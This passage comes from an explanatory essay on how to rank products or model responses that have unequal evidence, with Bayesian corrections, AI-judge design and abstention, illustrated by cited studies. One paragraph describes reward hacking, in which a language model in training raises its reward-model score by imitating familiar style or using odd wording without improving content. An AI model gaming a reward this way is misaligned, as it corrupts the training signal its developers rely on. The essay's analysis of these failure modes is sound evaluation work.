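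Sellers and developers can gain an advantage without faking evidence. In the mock shop that Allouah and colleagues built, rewriting a product's description raised its average share of purchases. Private testing on Arena's leaderboard is a form of relisting in which the developer withdraws the unlucky versions before anyone sees them. Ranking by the lower bound would not remove this gain, because every version would have a similar interval.

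The corrections for reward models can also be exploited. If a developer penalises responses that look unfamiliar, a language model in training can raise its score by imitating the style of responses that are well represented in the reward model's training data, without improving the content. If the developer rewards unfamiliarity, odd wording alone may earn the bonus. Both problems arise because the uncertainty estimate depends on how the reward model represents a response, which is only partly related to whether it has judged the response correctly.

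### Changes to what AI judges see

An AI judge applies no explicit formula to the number of reviews, so developers have to change its input or the answers it can give. Hiding the review counts would stop a judge from treating a high count as a merit. But a judge given only the averages, 4.6 and 4.9 stars, would reasonably pick B, so hiding the counts amounts to ranking by raw average.

The developer would do better to calculate the posterior means first and show the judge 4.58 and 4.48. The judge could then assess what the formula leaves out, such as whether a phone case fits the buyer's phone. The developer could instead show the averages, the counts and the prior, stating that accessories average 3.73 stars and that a product's own average deserves as much weight as that figure only once the product has three or four reviews. The judge would then have to do the calculation, so the developer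 should check its results, for example by doubling the number of reviews of a two-star product.

Hiding names removes fame and group membership as shortcuts, but only if nothing else in the text reveals them. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models pairs of résumés with the same qualifications but different signals of race and gender, so the right response was to abstain. The models generally abstained less often when awards or memberships stated the applicant's group than when only the name suggested it. Deleting names would therefore have left the more disruptive signals in place. When awards or memberships stated the group, the models wrongly preferred white men in 14% of cases and applicants from the other groups in 24% on average.

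A developer can also equalise the descriptions, either by cutting the longer one or by filling in the same list of facts for each product. Cutting discards evidence, while a fixed list shows which facts are missing and could lead the judge to penalise products with gaps.

However, more text is not always better evidence. Doug Turnbull, who blogs about search engines at softwaredoug, had a language model decide which of two pieces of furniture better matched a customer's search. When the model saw only the products' names, its choices agreed with human ratings on 75.1% of 1,000 pairs. When it saw only their descriptions, they agreed on 70.3% of the pairs it decided. The test measured relevance to a search, not quality, and the model always saw the same kind of information about both products.

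### Letting a judge abstain or ask for more

Turnbull also let the model answer "neither" when it lacked evidence, and tried keeping only the verdicts that didn't change when he swapped the two products. These are the results using names.

| Method | Pairs decided | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | 100% | 75.1% |
| May answer "neither" | 17.1% | 85.4% |
| Must choose, same verdict in both orders | 65.8% | 88.0% |
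| May answer "neither", same verdict in both orders | 11.9% | 90.8% |

Letting the model abstain improved accuracy but left most pairs undecided, perhaps partly because the prompt told it to answer "neither" unless it had compelling evidence. Judging each pair in both orders was more accurate and left fewer pairs undecided, but it doubled the number of judgements.

The fallback used when the judge abstains can matter more than the judge's accuracy. If a shop uses its existing ranking for the other 83% of pairs, established products keep their places. Sending those pairs to a person or giving the less-documented product a trial would help settle them.

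Models also differ in when they abstain. When one applicant in the résumé study was clearly better qualified, Castleman and colleagues found that needless abstentions made up a median of 93% of the models' errors. When software engineering applicants were equally qualified, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly abstained 99% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 18%. These tests measure whether a model can recognise a tie. A judge that lacks evidence needs an answer other than a tie, because "equally good" and "not enough information" call for different next steps.

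Asking for the missing information would be more useful than abstaining, but models may not do it unprompted. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, more than half of which were ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given the question to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. They asked even less often when they were also given relevant passages.

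This suggests asking an AI judge whether it has enough evidence before asking which option is better. A developer would have to accept some unnecessary requests for more evidence, since most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. A request also helps only if someone can answer it. A seller can tell the judge how long a kettle's warranty lasts, but no one can supply the 144 reviews that a new product lacks.

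People can check a sample of the judge's scores instead. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human reviews are needed when AI ratings are available for every item. Suppose that without AI ratings, it would take 200 human reviews to estimate the average precisely enough, and that the AI ratings account for 70% of the variation in human ones. With 2,000 AI ratings, 65 human reviews would be enough. At least 60 would be needed however many AI ratings were added.

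Assigning more of the human reviews to the kinds of item the AI judge rates less reliably also helps. In Kim's example, the AI ratings account for 80% of the variation in human ratings for half of 1,000 items and 30% for the other half. The best plan uses 94 reviews, 33 from the first half and 61 from the second, compared with about 101 if the reviews are spread evenly. The largest reduction in Kim's comparisons was 12.9%. Such a sample could show that a judge underrates products with few reviews as a class, which is what a developer needs to know to correct the prior mean, but it would not show which of those products deserve a higher score.

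### When to use each rule

Someone making a single choice with a reliable prior should normally use the posterior mean. If the choice could cause serious or permanent harm, the lower bound is safer, as long as some acceptable option has plenty of evidence. If every option has little evidence, one will still have the highest lower bound, but it may be better to choose nothing until someone has run a test.

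For repeated choices with small, reversible losses, the upper bound or Thompson sampling is worth the short-term losses, as long as the system that makes the choices gets the feedback. A shop that never records returns or complaints would take those losses without learning from the trials.

The posterior mean is less reliable when its prior is unreliable, and the remedy depends on what data the evaluator has or can collect. A site with thousands of similar products can estimate the prior from its own records. A developer with a fixed dataset usually can't do this for new responses unlike those in the dataset, and this is the strongest case for a penalty. If further trials are possible, the developer should pick some of the options to test at random. Options chosen for their high upper bounds are not typical of those with little evidence, so their results would give a misleading prior for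 the rest.

The raw average is adequate when every option has about the same amount of evidence, or when all of them have so much that the corrections hardly change the scores.

Some systems need different rules at different stages. A developer collecting comparisons can use the upper bound to decide which responses annotators see, then use the lower bound to decide which responses to train the language model toward. The upper bound's uncertainty bonus can then expose the reward model's mistakes before they affect the language model.
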